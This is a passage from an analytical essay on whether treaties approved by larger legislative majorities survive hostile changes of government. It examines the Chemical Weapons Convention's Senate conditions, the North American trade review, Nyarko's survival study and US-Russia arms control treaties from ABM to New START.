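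All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes. Approval needed 67 votes, so the conditions decided the outcome if at least eight of those Republicans would otherwise have voted no. The roll call doesn't show which conditions won votes, because the Senate adopted all 28 together, according to the Congressional Record. The best clues are the objections that the conditions answered, described in the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Opponents feared that the United States would have to help Iran or Cuba build chemical defences, so the president had to certify that the United States would give certain states only medical antidotes and treatment. Another condition addressed concerns about unreasonable searches by requiring a warrant when a site's owner refused inspectors entry. Others protected export controls, intelligence sources and the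 military use of riot-control agents.

Clinton also made a concession outside the resolution. On the day of the vote, he wrote to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology. Lott then voted for ratification. Clinton's promise thus helped to secure approval, much as Helfer's insurance argument predicts.

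The Senate removed five further conditions that would have prevented ratification, including one that required Russia to ratify first. Russia did not ratify until November 1997, so this condition would have kept the United States out for at least six months after the convention entered into force on 29 April. Clinton could meet the 28 conditions that remained. He made the required certifications the day after the vote and ratified in time for the United States to be an original member. The Senate had faced a deadline because, under the 65-state trigger, the convention was about to take effect whether or not the United States joined.

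Several conditions were meant to last beyond Clinton's presidency. One bound later presidents to the interpretation of the treaty that the Senate and the administration had shared in 1997. Another required the president to certify each year that the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports, was still effective. A president who could not certify this had to consult the Senate about a resolution of continued adherence. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) reported that the administration was still making the certification in 2020, under the third president after Clinton. But the condition does not specify what happens if the Senate refuses the resolution. A president who wanted to leave the treaty could refuse to certify and use that as a political justification, while one who wanted to stay could probably do so after consulting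 the Senate.

Other conditions weakened the convention in practice. One barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. In 1998 Congress added a second exemption to the law implementing the convention, which let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. The chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already accepted the convention's own protections for secrets. Amy Smithson, a chemical weapons analyst, warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that other countries would exploit such exemptions. Russia, China, India and some American allies later threatened to copy them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004). Russian legislators also attached conditions to the START II nuclear treaty.

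The damage done by the exemptions is hard to measure. By early 2004 no member had requested a challenge inspection, and inspectors rarely took samples. Laboratory analysis could still be decisive when suspicions arose, and it had earlier exposed as false Iraq's denials that it had put the nerve agent VX into weapons. The Senate's funding conditions were also risky, because they capped the American contribution and withheld part of it in some circumstances, and the convention takes away the vote of a member that falls too far behind on its payments.

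The central American commitment nevertheless survived. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023, under the fourth president after Clinton and more than a decade after its final deadline. The conditions may have contributed little to this, because Congress had ordered most of these weapons destroyed in 1985, as Tucker notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. They helped the treaty through the Senate, but the United States would probably have destroyed its stockpile without the treaty.

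### The North American trade review

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, combines a fixed term with a scheduled review. During the negotiations, the Trump administration proposed that the agreement expire after five years unless all three countries renewed it. The three countries settled on a 16-year term and a joint review in the sixth year, at which they could extend the agreement for another 16. If any of them declined, they would hold a review every year until it expired. Any party could leave on six months' notice. Congress approved the agreement by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate.

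On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the North American trade agreement (Lawder, 2026, *US declines to extend North American trade deal*). The administration wanted changes that would bring manufacturing jobs back and reduce American trade deficits. Mexico agreed to take part in annual reviews and continued separate talks with Washington. The agreement remains in force until 2036 unless a party leaves. In early November it had still not been extended, and the United States was charging 50 percent tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*.

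Trump, who refused to renew the agreement, had negotiated it himself in his first term, and Joe Biden had kept it. The Senate had approved it with 89 votes, but that did not secure its renewal. Still, the review let Trump express dissatisfaction without withdrawing, a stronger step that could have taken effect by January 2027. If the agreement lasts long enough, the presidents who take office in 2029 and 2033 will have a chance to renew it before it expires. That chance is less reassuring to a company deciding whether to build a factory that will operate for 25 years, and the annual reviews give Washington repeated opportunities to ask for concessions.

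### When a renewal date helps opponents

Opponents of a treaty of unlimited duration have to act to end it, but if the treaty needs renewal, they only have to refuse or delay. Finke adds that an expiry date gives interest groups a moment to focus their lobbying on, and that companies expecting a restriction to end can prepare in advance.

In the earlier model, a treaty with a 10 percent risk of withdrawal at each turnover had a 66 percent chance of surviving four of them. Suppose the parties instead agree to eight-year terms during which nobody may leave, with two renewals in the same 16 years. The treaty is then more likely to survive only if the risk of refusal at each renewal is below 19 percent. If three countries must all agree and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, that risk is 27 percent, and the treaty has a 53 percent chance of surviving both renewals. The rule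 for renewal can therefore matter as much as the length of the term. A treaty that continues unless a majority votes to end it is much more likely to last than one that any single party can let expire.

Koremenos would reply that renegotiation lowers the risk of refusal, because the parties can correct terms that have become unfair. The coffee agreements support this up to a point, since they lasted through several changes in quotas. But in 1989 the members could not agree on a new distribution of quotas, the system collapsed and prices fell steeply. Koremenos counts the end of the cartel as a success because, in her view, the cartel had solved the problems that led states to create it, though growers who lost much of their income that year had reason to disagree.

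Expiry also avoids the restrictions on withdrawal that Congress and some courts have imposed. A president who lets a fixed-term treaty lapse has not withdrawn from it, so a ban like the 2023 law on NATO withdrawal would not apply. If renewal requires a new Senate vote, 34 senators can block it even when the president wants to continue. If the president can renew the treaty alone, whoever is in office on the expiry date can end it by not renewing it.

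## Does the vote at ratification predict survival?

The largest body of evidence is Nyarko's study of 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, in which treaties outlasted executive agreements. Defenders of the two-thirds rule can cite this result, but the study compares treaties with executive agreements, and every treaty in it had the consent of at least two thirds of the senators present. It therefore cannot show whether a treaty approved by 95 votes is more likely to last than one approved by 68.

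### How the study measured survival

The State Department publishes an annual list, *Treaties in Force*, of the agreements it considers binding on the United States, and a companion guide records which ones were removed since the previous year. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it left the list. He identified treaties by the document number the Senate assigns to each one it receives. About 5 percent of the agreements he studied, or roughly 400, were treaties. One agreement in five had ended by 2012, and those that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average.

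That average is a poor measure of how long agreements last because it leaves out the 80 percent still in force, including the most durable ones. An agreement signed in 2008 had lasted four years by 2012, and nobody could know how much longer it would continue. Statisticians call such cases censored. Treating them as if they ended in 2012 would understate how long they last.

Survival analysis solves this problem by counting each agreement for as long as researchers can observe it. For each year of age, they divide the number of agreements that ended at that age by the number that had reached it. The result is the hazard, the chance that an agreement that has lasted that long will end in the coming year. If the hazard is a constant 1.7 percent, about 60 percent of agreements are still in force after 30 years (0.983 to the 30th power). If it is a constant 0.5 percent, about 86 percent are.

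Nyarko's main model, the Cox model, does not assume a constant hazard. It lets the hazard rise and fall with age in any pattern and estimates how much each characteristic multiplies it:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

In this formula, h₀(t) is the hazard of an executive agreement at age t, x is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and β is the number to be estimated. If β is −1.2, then e^(−1.2) is about 0.3, so a treaty's hazard is about 30 percent of an executive agreement's at every age. The model assumes that this ratio stays the same as agreements age. In a formal test, 31 of 264 variables violated that assumption, but the treaty variable did not. A second model, designed for annual data, also showed treaties lasting longer.

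### The size of the difference

Nyarko illustrates the result with a typical agreement, one on defence signed with Mexico under Ronald Reagan. He estimates that it had a 14 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 40 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. The conclusion of his draft gives 15 and 50 percent instead, but those figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the yearly risks without allowing for agreements that have already ended. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a 39 percent chance of ending.

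Spread evenly over 30 years, the 14 and 40 percent amount to a risk of about 2 percent per four-year presidential term for the treaty and 7 percent for the executive agreement. Both figures include agreements that expired, yet they are low compared with the risks of 5 to 30 percent in the earlier table on repeated turnovers. Most agreements are too routine for a new president to have an opinion on them. A foreign government can therefore learn little from these averages about the few agreements that a presidential candidate has promised to abandon.

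To test rival explanations, Nyarko added controls in steps. If presidents used treaties only out of habit in certain subjects, the difference should have disappeared when he compared agreements within each subject. He sorted the agreements into 38 subjects, in which the share of treaties ranged from 1 percent for defence to 94 percent for extradition. He also controlled for the president who signed the agreement, the partner country, divided government and the share of Senate seats held by the president's party. One version replaced the seat share with a score that also reflects how consistently each party votes together. The difference remained statistically significant in every version.

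The State Department's list does not separate sole executive agreements from those that Congress authorised. As a check, Nyarko assumed that the shortest-lived agreements were the sole executive ones and removed them, up to 10 percent of the sample, but treaties still lasted longer.

But Cohen (2019) points out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"* that congressional-executive agreements Congress approved after negotiation may last about as long as treaties, while those it authorised in advance tend to end sooner. Hathaway proposed that Congress vote on finished texts, so Nyarko's study is not strong evidence against her. It may even suggest that agreements last longer when a legislature approves them individually, whether by two thirds of one chamber or by majorities in both. Congress has approved too few agreements after negotiation to settle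 the point.

Nyarko came closest to testing the effect of the vote's difficulty when he split the sample by the president's strength in the Senate. When the president's position was weak, a treaty's hazard was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's, and when it was strong, about 31 percent. The lower figure for weak presidents fits both the signalling theory, in which a harder vote is a more convincing signal, and the screening argument, since a weak president needs more votes from the other party. But the gap is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats, which left little variation.

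### Agreements designed to end

Nyarko's controls account fairly well for the theories that presidents choose treaties out of habit or based on how many senators are friendly, but they don't address Koremenos's main objection, that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. In her American sample, executive agreements were more likely than treaties to have limited terms and much more likely to cover matters whose future benefits were hard to predict. Neither difference was plausibly due to chance.

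The difference in terms could in principle account for Nyarko's whole result. Suppose 55 percent of fixed-term agreements and 5 percent of open-ended ones end within 30 years, whether they are treaties or executive agreements. If executive agreements have fixed terms much more often than treaties do, the overall rates match his estimates.

| Route | Share with a fixed term | Fixed-term agreements that end | Open-ended agreements that end | All agreements that end |
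|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 18% | 55% | 5% | 14% |
| Executive agreement | 70% | 55% | 5% | 40% |

The figures in the table are invented, and the real effect of fixed terms could be much smaller. Controlling for subject removes part of the problem, because it compares food-aid agreements with other agricultural agreements, not with extradition treaties. But two agreements on the same subject can still run for different terms. Nyarko replies that governments may choose a short term because they doubt each other's reliability, in which case expiry is some evidence about commitment. Swaine agrees this is possible but notes that nobody knows how often it happens or which side's reliability was in doubt.

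Koremenos also objects to assuming that a long-lived treaty was a serious promise. The United States remains a party to the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date and, in her view, required little change in American conduct. The coffee agreements are no longer on the list, but they committed the United States to help enforce export quotas meant to raise the price of coffee it imported. All of these were Article II treaties, so the example does not favour either route, but it shows why ranking treaties by lifetime can put undemanding promises at the top.

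### Why agreements leave the list

The State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. Swaine points out that the United States may have withdrawn, the partner may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only the first clearly reflects on American reliability. An agreement that a government has violated or forgotten may also remain on the list for decades. The study therefore measures legal survival and does not show whether anyone still carried out the agreement.

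A more serious gap for the question of turnover is that the controls cover the circumstances in which an agreement was signed, but not who was president when it ended or whether that president had opposed it. If the administration that signed an agreement replaced it after three years, the study counts this the same as withdrawal by a hostile successor. Researchers could fill the gap by coding the reason for each ending. About 1,600 agreements ended during the period, so this would be slow but feasible.

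### Choosing the route with the outcome in mind

A comparison of routes is hard to interpret if presidents use them for different kinds of agreement, as Taylor's account of the Senate suggests they do. The Obama administration kept the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement away from the Senate, while the minor treaties her committee got through covered matters such as fisheries, maritime boundaries and access to printed works. Donald Trump abandoned both the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement in his first term. If they could have gone through the Senate, they would probably have faced the same hostility, though withdrawing might have done him more political damage.

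Cohen suggests that presidents may send agreements to the Senate when they want legislators to share responsibility, or when a defeat would do them little harm. Of the three prominent agreements Taylor discusses, the White House sent only the disability convention to the Senate, and it was arguably the one whose failure would have mattered least to the administration. If this is typical, the agreements sent to the Senate tend to be ones that nobody urgently needs to put into effect and that later governments have little reason to attack.

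Nyarko replies that controlling for subject barely changed his estimates. For selection to explain the result, differences within a subject would have to matter more than differences between subjects. For example, two tax agreements would have to differ more than a tax agreement and an arms control agreement. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that presidents reserve treaties for particular fields. It is less persuasive against Taylor, who argues that a famous agreement and an obscure one on the same subject face very different politics. But her examples come from 2013 to 2018, after Nyarko's data end, and presidents in the 1980s and 1990s may have been less selective, since they sent the Senate many more treaties.

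### Changes of leadership in other countries

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) tests the effect of turnover more directly, using data on bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. It examines whether states were more likely to end alliances before their scheduled end dates when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. This is a better measure of hostile turnover than a change of leader alone. A change in the supporting groups made an early end more likely in nondemocratic states but had no effect in democracies.

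Like *Premature Alliance Termination*, the study counts only early endings, so it avoids Koremenos's objection to Nyarko. Its result for democracies poses a problem for defenders of a high threshold. Few democracies require a supermajority for treaties, so something other than a two-thirds vote was probably protecting their alliances. Courts, a free press and competition for moderate voters may make a new democratic government slower to break promises. The result may not extend to treaties that divide the parties at home, because an alliance responds to a foreign threat that the next government usually sees in much the same way.

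Data on international organisations also cast doubt on the idea that turnover explains most withdrawals. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914 and describes withdrawal as typically a costly, strategic move by a state that wants the organisation to change, and often a temporary one. If this is right, many exits are attempts to bargain, and a count of withdrawals overstates how many commitments have permanently ended.

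In earlier work, the same two researchers compared possible causes of withdrawal across 493 organisations since 1945, with about 200 exits. States left mainly for geopolitical reasons, when their foreign policy preferences diverged from those of other members or when other states had left. Levels of democracy were the next most important factor. The researchers also considered domestic politics, including changes in a government's political orientation and the rise of nationalist parties, but these were not the main drivers. Later research has found a larger role for nationalism. The comparison covers only formal withdrawal from organisations, so it excludes treaties without an organisation and governments that stay in but stop paying or attending.

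The two sets of studies suggest that a hostile turnover is less dangerous in a democracy than the earlier models assumed. Neither includes the size of the vote at ratification, so they cannot show whether a larger vote reduces the danger further. The recent exits of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger from the West African regional bloc ECOWAS also fit the alliance research. All three left in January 2025 under military governments that had taken power in coups.

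### The Panama Canal treaties

The two Panama Canal treaties each won 68 votes in 1978, 52 from Democrats and 16 from Republicans. One transferred the canal to Panama at the end of 1999, and the other let the United States act to keep the canal neutral afterward. Reagan, who had opposed the transfer, became president in January 1981 with a Republican majority in the Senate. Frank Church, a Democrat who had helped lead the treaties through the Senate, had just lost his seat.

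The screening argument explains part of what happened next. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had voted for the treaties despite the risk to his presidential ambitions. He became majority leader as Reagan took office and later served as Reagan's chief of staff. Reagan would have had to overrule the man he relied on to pass the rest of his programme in order to abandon the treaties.

By 1981, however, leaving had also become difficult for reasons unrelated to the vote. The treaties had taken effect in October 1979, abolishing the Canal Zone, a strip of territory under American control. Congress had passed a law to run the canal under the new terms, although the House at first rejected the final version. Neither treaty had a withdrawal clause, so Reagan could not have left just by giving notice. An open breach would have put the canal at risk. Omar Torrijos, the Panamanian leader,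 said after the final Senate vote that his forces had been ready to attack it if the treaties failed.

Reagan gave up little by keeping the treaties. Until the end of 1999 the United States could station troops in Panama, and Americans held five of the nine seats on the board that ran the canal. The final transfer would take place under a later president. George H. W. Bush cited protecting the canal treaty as one of his reasons for invading Panama in December 1989.

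The dispute continued after the transfer, and in his inaugural address in January 2025, Trump said the United States would take the canal back. Reagan could leave the final step to a successor, but by 2025 Panama had run the canal for 25 years, and reversing the transfer would have meant taking territory from another state.

### The Prespa Agreement

In June 2018 Greece and the country now called North Macedonia signed the Prespa Agreement, which settled a dispute dating from 1991 over that country's right to call itself Macedonia. The country agreed to change its name, and Greece agreed to stop blocking its entry into NATO and its path to the European Union. The Greek parliament approved the agreement in January 2019 by 153 votes to 146. The main opposition party, New Democracy, voted against it, and polls showed that most Greeks disliked it. New Democracy won the election that July, and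 its leader, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, kept Greece in the agreement.

By then, Greece had received most of what it had been promised. North Macedonia had changed its constitution before the Greek vote and had begun using its new name. If Mitsotakis had abandoned the agreement, North Macedonia could have gone back to calling itself Macedonia, a name that most of the world's governments had already accepted. He would also have angered Greece's allies, who wanted North Macedonia in NATO. By staying in the agreement, he kept useful leverage, since Greece could still veto North Macedonia's entry into the EU if it broke the terms. He could also keep blaming the previous government for the concessions.

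The text reinforced these incentives by declaring the agreement irrevocable and indefinite. Mitsotakis kept the agreement but delayed parliamentary approval of three follow-up agreements on cooperation with North Macedonia, so it survived more fully in law than in practice.

North Macedonia later had a hostile change of government too. Its constitutional amendments needed two thirds of the 120-seat parliament, or 80 votes, and received 81. The main opposition party boycotted the vote and came to power in 2024. At her inauguration that May, the new president, whom the party had nominated, called the country Macedonia, and the Greek ambassador walked out. The new government nevertheless kept the official name. Greece had approved the agreement by a bare majority and North Macedonia by a supermajority, but in both countries opponents who came to power complained about the agreement and stayed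 in it. Both governments had more to lose than to gain by leaving, and North Macedonia would probably have lost its chance of joining the EU.

### From cases to averages

The Prespa agreement shows that a commitment can survive its opponents without a supermajority in every member's legislature. The Panama Canal treaties passed with 68 votes, one more than the 67 required. Because that is still a supermajority, they show only that a treaty can survive without votes to spare. Broad support does not guarantee survival. The United States has announced its departure from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate approved unanimously, and has left arms control treaties that passed almost without opposition.

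These cases don't show how much an extra vote helps on average. People remember Panama and Prespa because it was surprising that their opponents kept them. Suppose that 20 narrowly approved treaties and 20 broadly approved ones each face a hostile successor government, and that 12 of the first group and 18 of the second survive. An author could accurately describe the 12 narrowly approved treaties that survived without revealing that the survival rate was 60 percent for that group and 90 percent for the other. To estimate the average effect, researchers need data on every treaty that faced a hostile successor, including those nobody writes about.

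Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the vote from the reasons for it. Undemanding treaties tend to win large majorities and would probably last anyway, which makes large votes look more useful than they are. Large votes could also look less useful than they are if presidents work hardest for extra votes when they expect a successor to attack the treaty. Some legal scholars argue that treaties with overwhelming support may be more likely to break down, perhaps because a treaty nobody fought over may have no organised group ready to defend it, while a party that won a hard fight for a treaty may treat its survival as a matter of pride.

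American data alone cannot show whether the ratification vote predicts survival, because a treaty that falls just short of two thirds never enters into force. Countries that ratify by simple majority would provide a wider range of votes. Besides the total vote, researchers could look at support within the party that later takes power. Sixteen of 38 Republican senators voted for the Panama Canal treaties, while no New Democracy legislators voted for the Prespa agreement in Greece.

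Even with such data, a moderate effect would be hard to detect. If 90 percent of broadly supported treaties and 80 percent of narrowly supported ones survive the arrival of a government that opposed them, researchers would need about 200 treaties in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Any one country probably has far fewer treaties that the incoming government had actively opposed and for which party votes are on record.

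## Arms control treaties across changes of government

The United States has made nuclear arms treaties with Moscow since 1972. Unlike most of the agreements in Nyarko's data, they limit what a country may build for its own defence, and presidential candidates have argued about them. The Senate approved each one separately, so they offer a small test of whether treaties with more support last longer.

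### Seven treaties and their votes

The table lists six of these treaties and Open Skies, which also has European and Canadian members. "Votes to spare" is the number of yes votes beyond the required two thirds of senators voting. START stands for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Date | Votes to spare | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 88–2 | 3 August 1972 | 28 | United States left, June 2002 |
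| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 93–5 | 27 May 1988 | 27 | United States left, August 2019 |
| START I | 93–6 | 1 October 1992 | 27 | Expired, December 2009 |
| Open Skies | Unanimous | 6 August 1993 | No count | United States left, November 2020 |
| START II | 87–4 | 26 January 1996 | 26 | Never took effect |
| Moscow Treaty | 95–0 | 6 March 2003 | 31 | New START replaced it, February 2011 |
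| New START | 71–26 | 22 December 2010 | 6 | Expired, February 2026 |

The vote counts are in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) for START I, the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) for the Moscow Treaty, and Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00298* for New START. The Federation of American Scientists' *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Open Skies Treaty* (1993), a White House announcement, reports unanimous approval of Open Skies but gives no count.

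The United States withdrew from three of these treaties, each of which had drawn no more than five votes against. New START had by far the closest vote, yet it lasted the full 15 years its text allowed. This does not show that large majorities weaken treaties, because New START's survival is almost no evidence about the effect of a close vote. Three of the five broadly supported treaties that took effect ended in American withdrawal, and if New START had faced the same 60 percent risk, it would still have had a 40 percent chance of surviving.

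The margins also reflect who negotiated the treaties. Republican presidents signed every treaty in the table except New START, which was the first arms deal with Russia that a Democratic administration negotiated and the Senate approved (The Washington Times, 2010). Democratic senators seem to support arms control whoever proposes it, while many Republicans support it mainly when their own president does. A vote of 93 to 5 may therefore owe as much to Ronald Reagan's standing in his party as to the treaty's merits. The presidents who later withdrew, George W. Bush and Donald Trump, were also Republicans, so the withdrawals came from the party that had negotiated the treaties rather than from the opposition, as defenders of the two-thirds rule would fear.

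The Moscow Treaty was the least demanding of these treaties and the only one the Senate approved unanimously in a roll-call vote. It was three pages long and had no verification provisions. It required each side to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, but the limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, the Arms Control Association reported. New START replaced it before then. Senators voted 50 to 44 to reject an amendment that would have required Senate approval for withdrawal from the Moscow Treaty, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Approves Moscow Treaty, March 6*.

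Six of the seven treaties took effect. Counting each treaty separately, they went through 19 changes of president, and the new president withdrew in three of those cases. This 16 percent rate is roughly in the middle of the 5 to 30 percent range used earlier for repeated turnovers. Trump made two of the three withdrawals, so a different result in the 2016 election might have changed the figure a good deal.

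### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two sites, with 100 interceptors at each, until they reduced the limit to one site in 1974. If neither side could block retaliation, neither could gain by striking first, and neither needed more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Lang (2017) recounts in *SMDC History* that the two senators who voted no, James Buckley and James Allen, thought it immoral to give up an available means of protecting the population. Their view had little support in 1972 but became American policy 30 years later.

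Reagan shared that view, but he tried to reinterpret the treaty instead of withdrawing from it. In 1985 his administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defences, which most senators understood it to ban. Congress refused to pay for such tests, and the Clinton administration returned to the older interpretation in 1993. Congress protected the treaty through its control of spending, which takes only an ordinary majority and does not depend on who has the power to withdraw.

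By the end of the 1990s, interceptors had improved and North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* reports that in January 1999 the Clinton administration announced it would seek amendments to the ABM Treaty to allow a defensive site in Alaska, and that several officials said the United States could withdraw if the talks failed. The pressure on the treaty therefore began before the change of government, though Clinton wanted to revise the treaty, while Bush thought the country would be better off without it.

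The ABM Treaty was of unlimited duration, but like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it let a party withdraw over extraordinary events. It required six months' notice, which President Bush gave on 13 December 2001 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*). In an article reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), Deputy Defence Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote that the United States could now do things the treaty had prevented, including testing interceptors at sea, developing an aircraft-mounted laser and sharing the technology with allies. He added that it would start building silos in Alaska the next day. The Pentagon later cancelled the laser, but the Alaskan interceptors are still in service.

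Only six senators who had been in office for the 1972 vote on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were still in the Senate when Bush gave notice of withdrawal. This supports Yoo's point that new senators may feel little attachment to treaties their predecessors approved. Democrats held a one-seat majority and many of them objected, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they dropped a plan to restrict missile defence tests that would break the treaty. The Arms Control Association reported that the treaty's end met largely with silence, even from Russia.

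### Violations and the INF and Open Skies exits

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The Senate spent five months examining the treaty and found flaws that the administration had missed. Secretary of State George Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle them with his Soviet counterpart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Defenders of the Senate procedure value this kind of disclosure, which probably made the treaty clearer but could not stop Russia from breaking it decades later.

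In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but it stayed in the treaty and tried to persuade Russia to comply again. Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile. In October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave, and that December NATO's members agreed that Russia was in violation. Trump's advisers also wanted missiles to match those of China, which was not bound by the treaty. The two administrations faced much the same Russian conduct but responded differently. The violation had weakened the case for staying, and the change of president determined when the United States left.

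The violations of Open Skies were smaller. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and near its border with Georgia, and in 2019 it refused to let a flight observe a military exercise. The United States also had less need for the flights, because its satellites could collect most of the same information. The allies had fewer satellites and wanted the United States to stay. Joe Biden condemned the withdrawal as a candidate. If Galbraith's argument is right, he could have rejoined as president under the Senate's 1993 consent, without a new vote. Instead, he told Russia in May 2021 that he would not rejoin, and Russia left that December.

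### START II and two sets of conditions

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, 17 days before Bush left office. The treaty would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one. Such missiles are tempting targets because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy many, so their owner has a reason to fire them early in a crisis.

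The Senate consented to START II in January 1996, with eight conditions binding the president and 12 declarations of its views (text in Federation of American Scientists, *START II Treaty*, 1996). Under one condition, the treaty would not bind the United States until the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, had acted. Under another, ratifying START II did not oblige the United States to accept any change to the ABM Treaty. The Senate also declared that missile defences were necessary and that any material change to START II, including its timetable, should come back to it for approval.

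Russian critics thought the treaty favoured the United States. Russia kept most of its warheads on the large land-based missiles that the treaty banned, while the United States kept most of its own on submarines. Either side could remove up to four warheads from a missile instead of destroying it. That was enough to make a three-warhead American missile legal, but most of the Russian missiles carried ten. The chairman of the Duma's defence committee estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles, costing $40 billion to $50 billion, to stay at the permitted level. Supporters replied that Russia's old missiles were wearing out anyway, so only a treaty could bring American numbers down to match.

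The Duma took five years to approve START II, and the Congressional Research Service attributes much of the delay to events outside the treaty. Yeltsin submitted it in 1995. In 1998, after he had forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, many deputies retaliated by refusing to consider his other priorities. American and British air strikes on Iraq that December caused another postponement, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia led the Duma to cancel a debate planned for April 1999. A change of government then revived the treaty. The Communists, who had led the opposition, lost ground in the December 1999 elections, and Yeltsin resigned. His successor, Vladimir Putin, made ratification a priority and won the vote on 14 April 2000 by 288 to 131.

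By then, Russian politicians who disliked START II had come to see it as leverage for preserving the ABM Treaty (Boese, 2002, *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*). Russia's ratification law, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000), defined six kinds of extraordinary event that would justify leaving START II, including American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the deployment of nuclear weapons in countries that had joined NATO since 1993. Under Article 9 of the law, Russia would not complete ratification until the United States had ratified several agreements signed in 1997, including some that clarified which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed.

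These conditions made it hard for the treaty to enter into force. Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in 1997 to give both sides five more years to destroy their missiles, and this change needed a new Senate vote. Article 9 tied that vote to the ABM agreements, which many Republicans opposed because they wanted the ABM Treaty to lapse. Republicans held 55 seats, more than enough to block the package, and Clinton never submitted it. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it no longer had a duty to respect START II's object and purpose. An American official told Boese that the Russian conditions had "made it impossible for START II to enter into force."

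Conditions also helped the Chemical Weapons Convention win ratification, but Clinton could meet those himself by certifying facts to the Senate. Meeting Article 9 of the Russian law required the votes of 67 American senators, most of whom had no reason to help the Duma preserve a treaty they wanted to end. Such conditions can win votes in one legislature by making the treaty depend on another. The Duma might not have approved START II without them, so they may have done little harm. The main loss was START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads. The Moscow Treaty had no such ban, and Russia began deploying a new missile of that type in 2010.

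### New START and the price of 71 votes

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections to check the numbers. The administration bargained mainly with Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, who had helped defeat the test-ban treaty in 1999. Kyl wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Obama offered about $80 billion over ten years and in November raised the figure to about $85 billion.

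Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections. Shortly afterwards Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year, and a Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association that "the price for New START just went up". If all 100 senators voted, the treaty needed nine Republican votes in the outgoing Senate and would need 14 in the new one, so the administration pressed for a vote in December. Thirteen Republicans and all 58 Democrats voted yes, according to Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010). Kyl voted no despite the administration's bargaining with him, though the spending probably helped it to win other senators' votes.

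The Senate also attached conditions. The president had to seek talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons, and if Congress later underfunded the modernisation plan, he had to report whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. The senators recorded their understanding that the treaty's only limit on missile defences was a narrow ban on converting missile launchers. The Duma responded with its own conditions (Isachenkov, *New START Clears 2nd Vote in Duma*, 2011) and then approved the treaty by 350 votes to 96 (The Moscow Times, *State Duma Ratifies New START*, 2011). Neither legislature required a further vote by the other before the treaty could take effect, and it did so 45 days after the Senate's vote.

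The spending has proved more durable than the treaty. In 2012 the administration postponed a plutonium plant it had promised, and Republicans accused it of breaking the bargain. But presidents of both parties continued the wider modernisation programme, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Modernisation did not depend on New START's survival, so trading their votes for it gave senators little reason to defend the treaty later.

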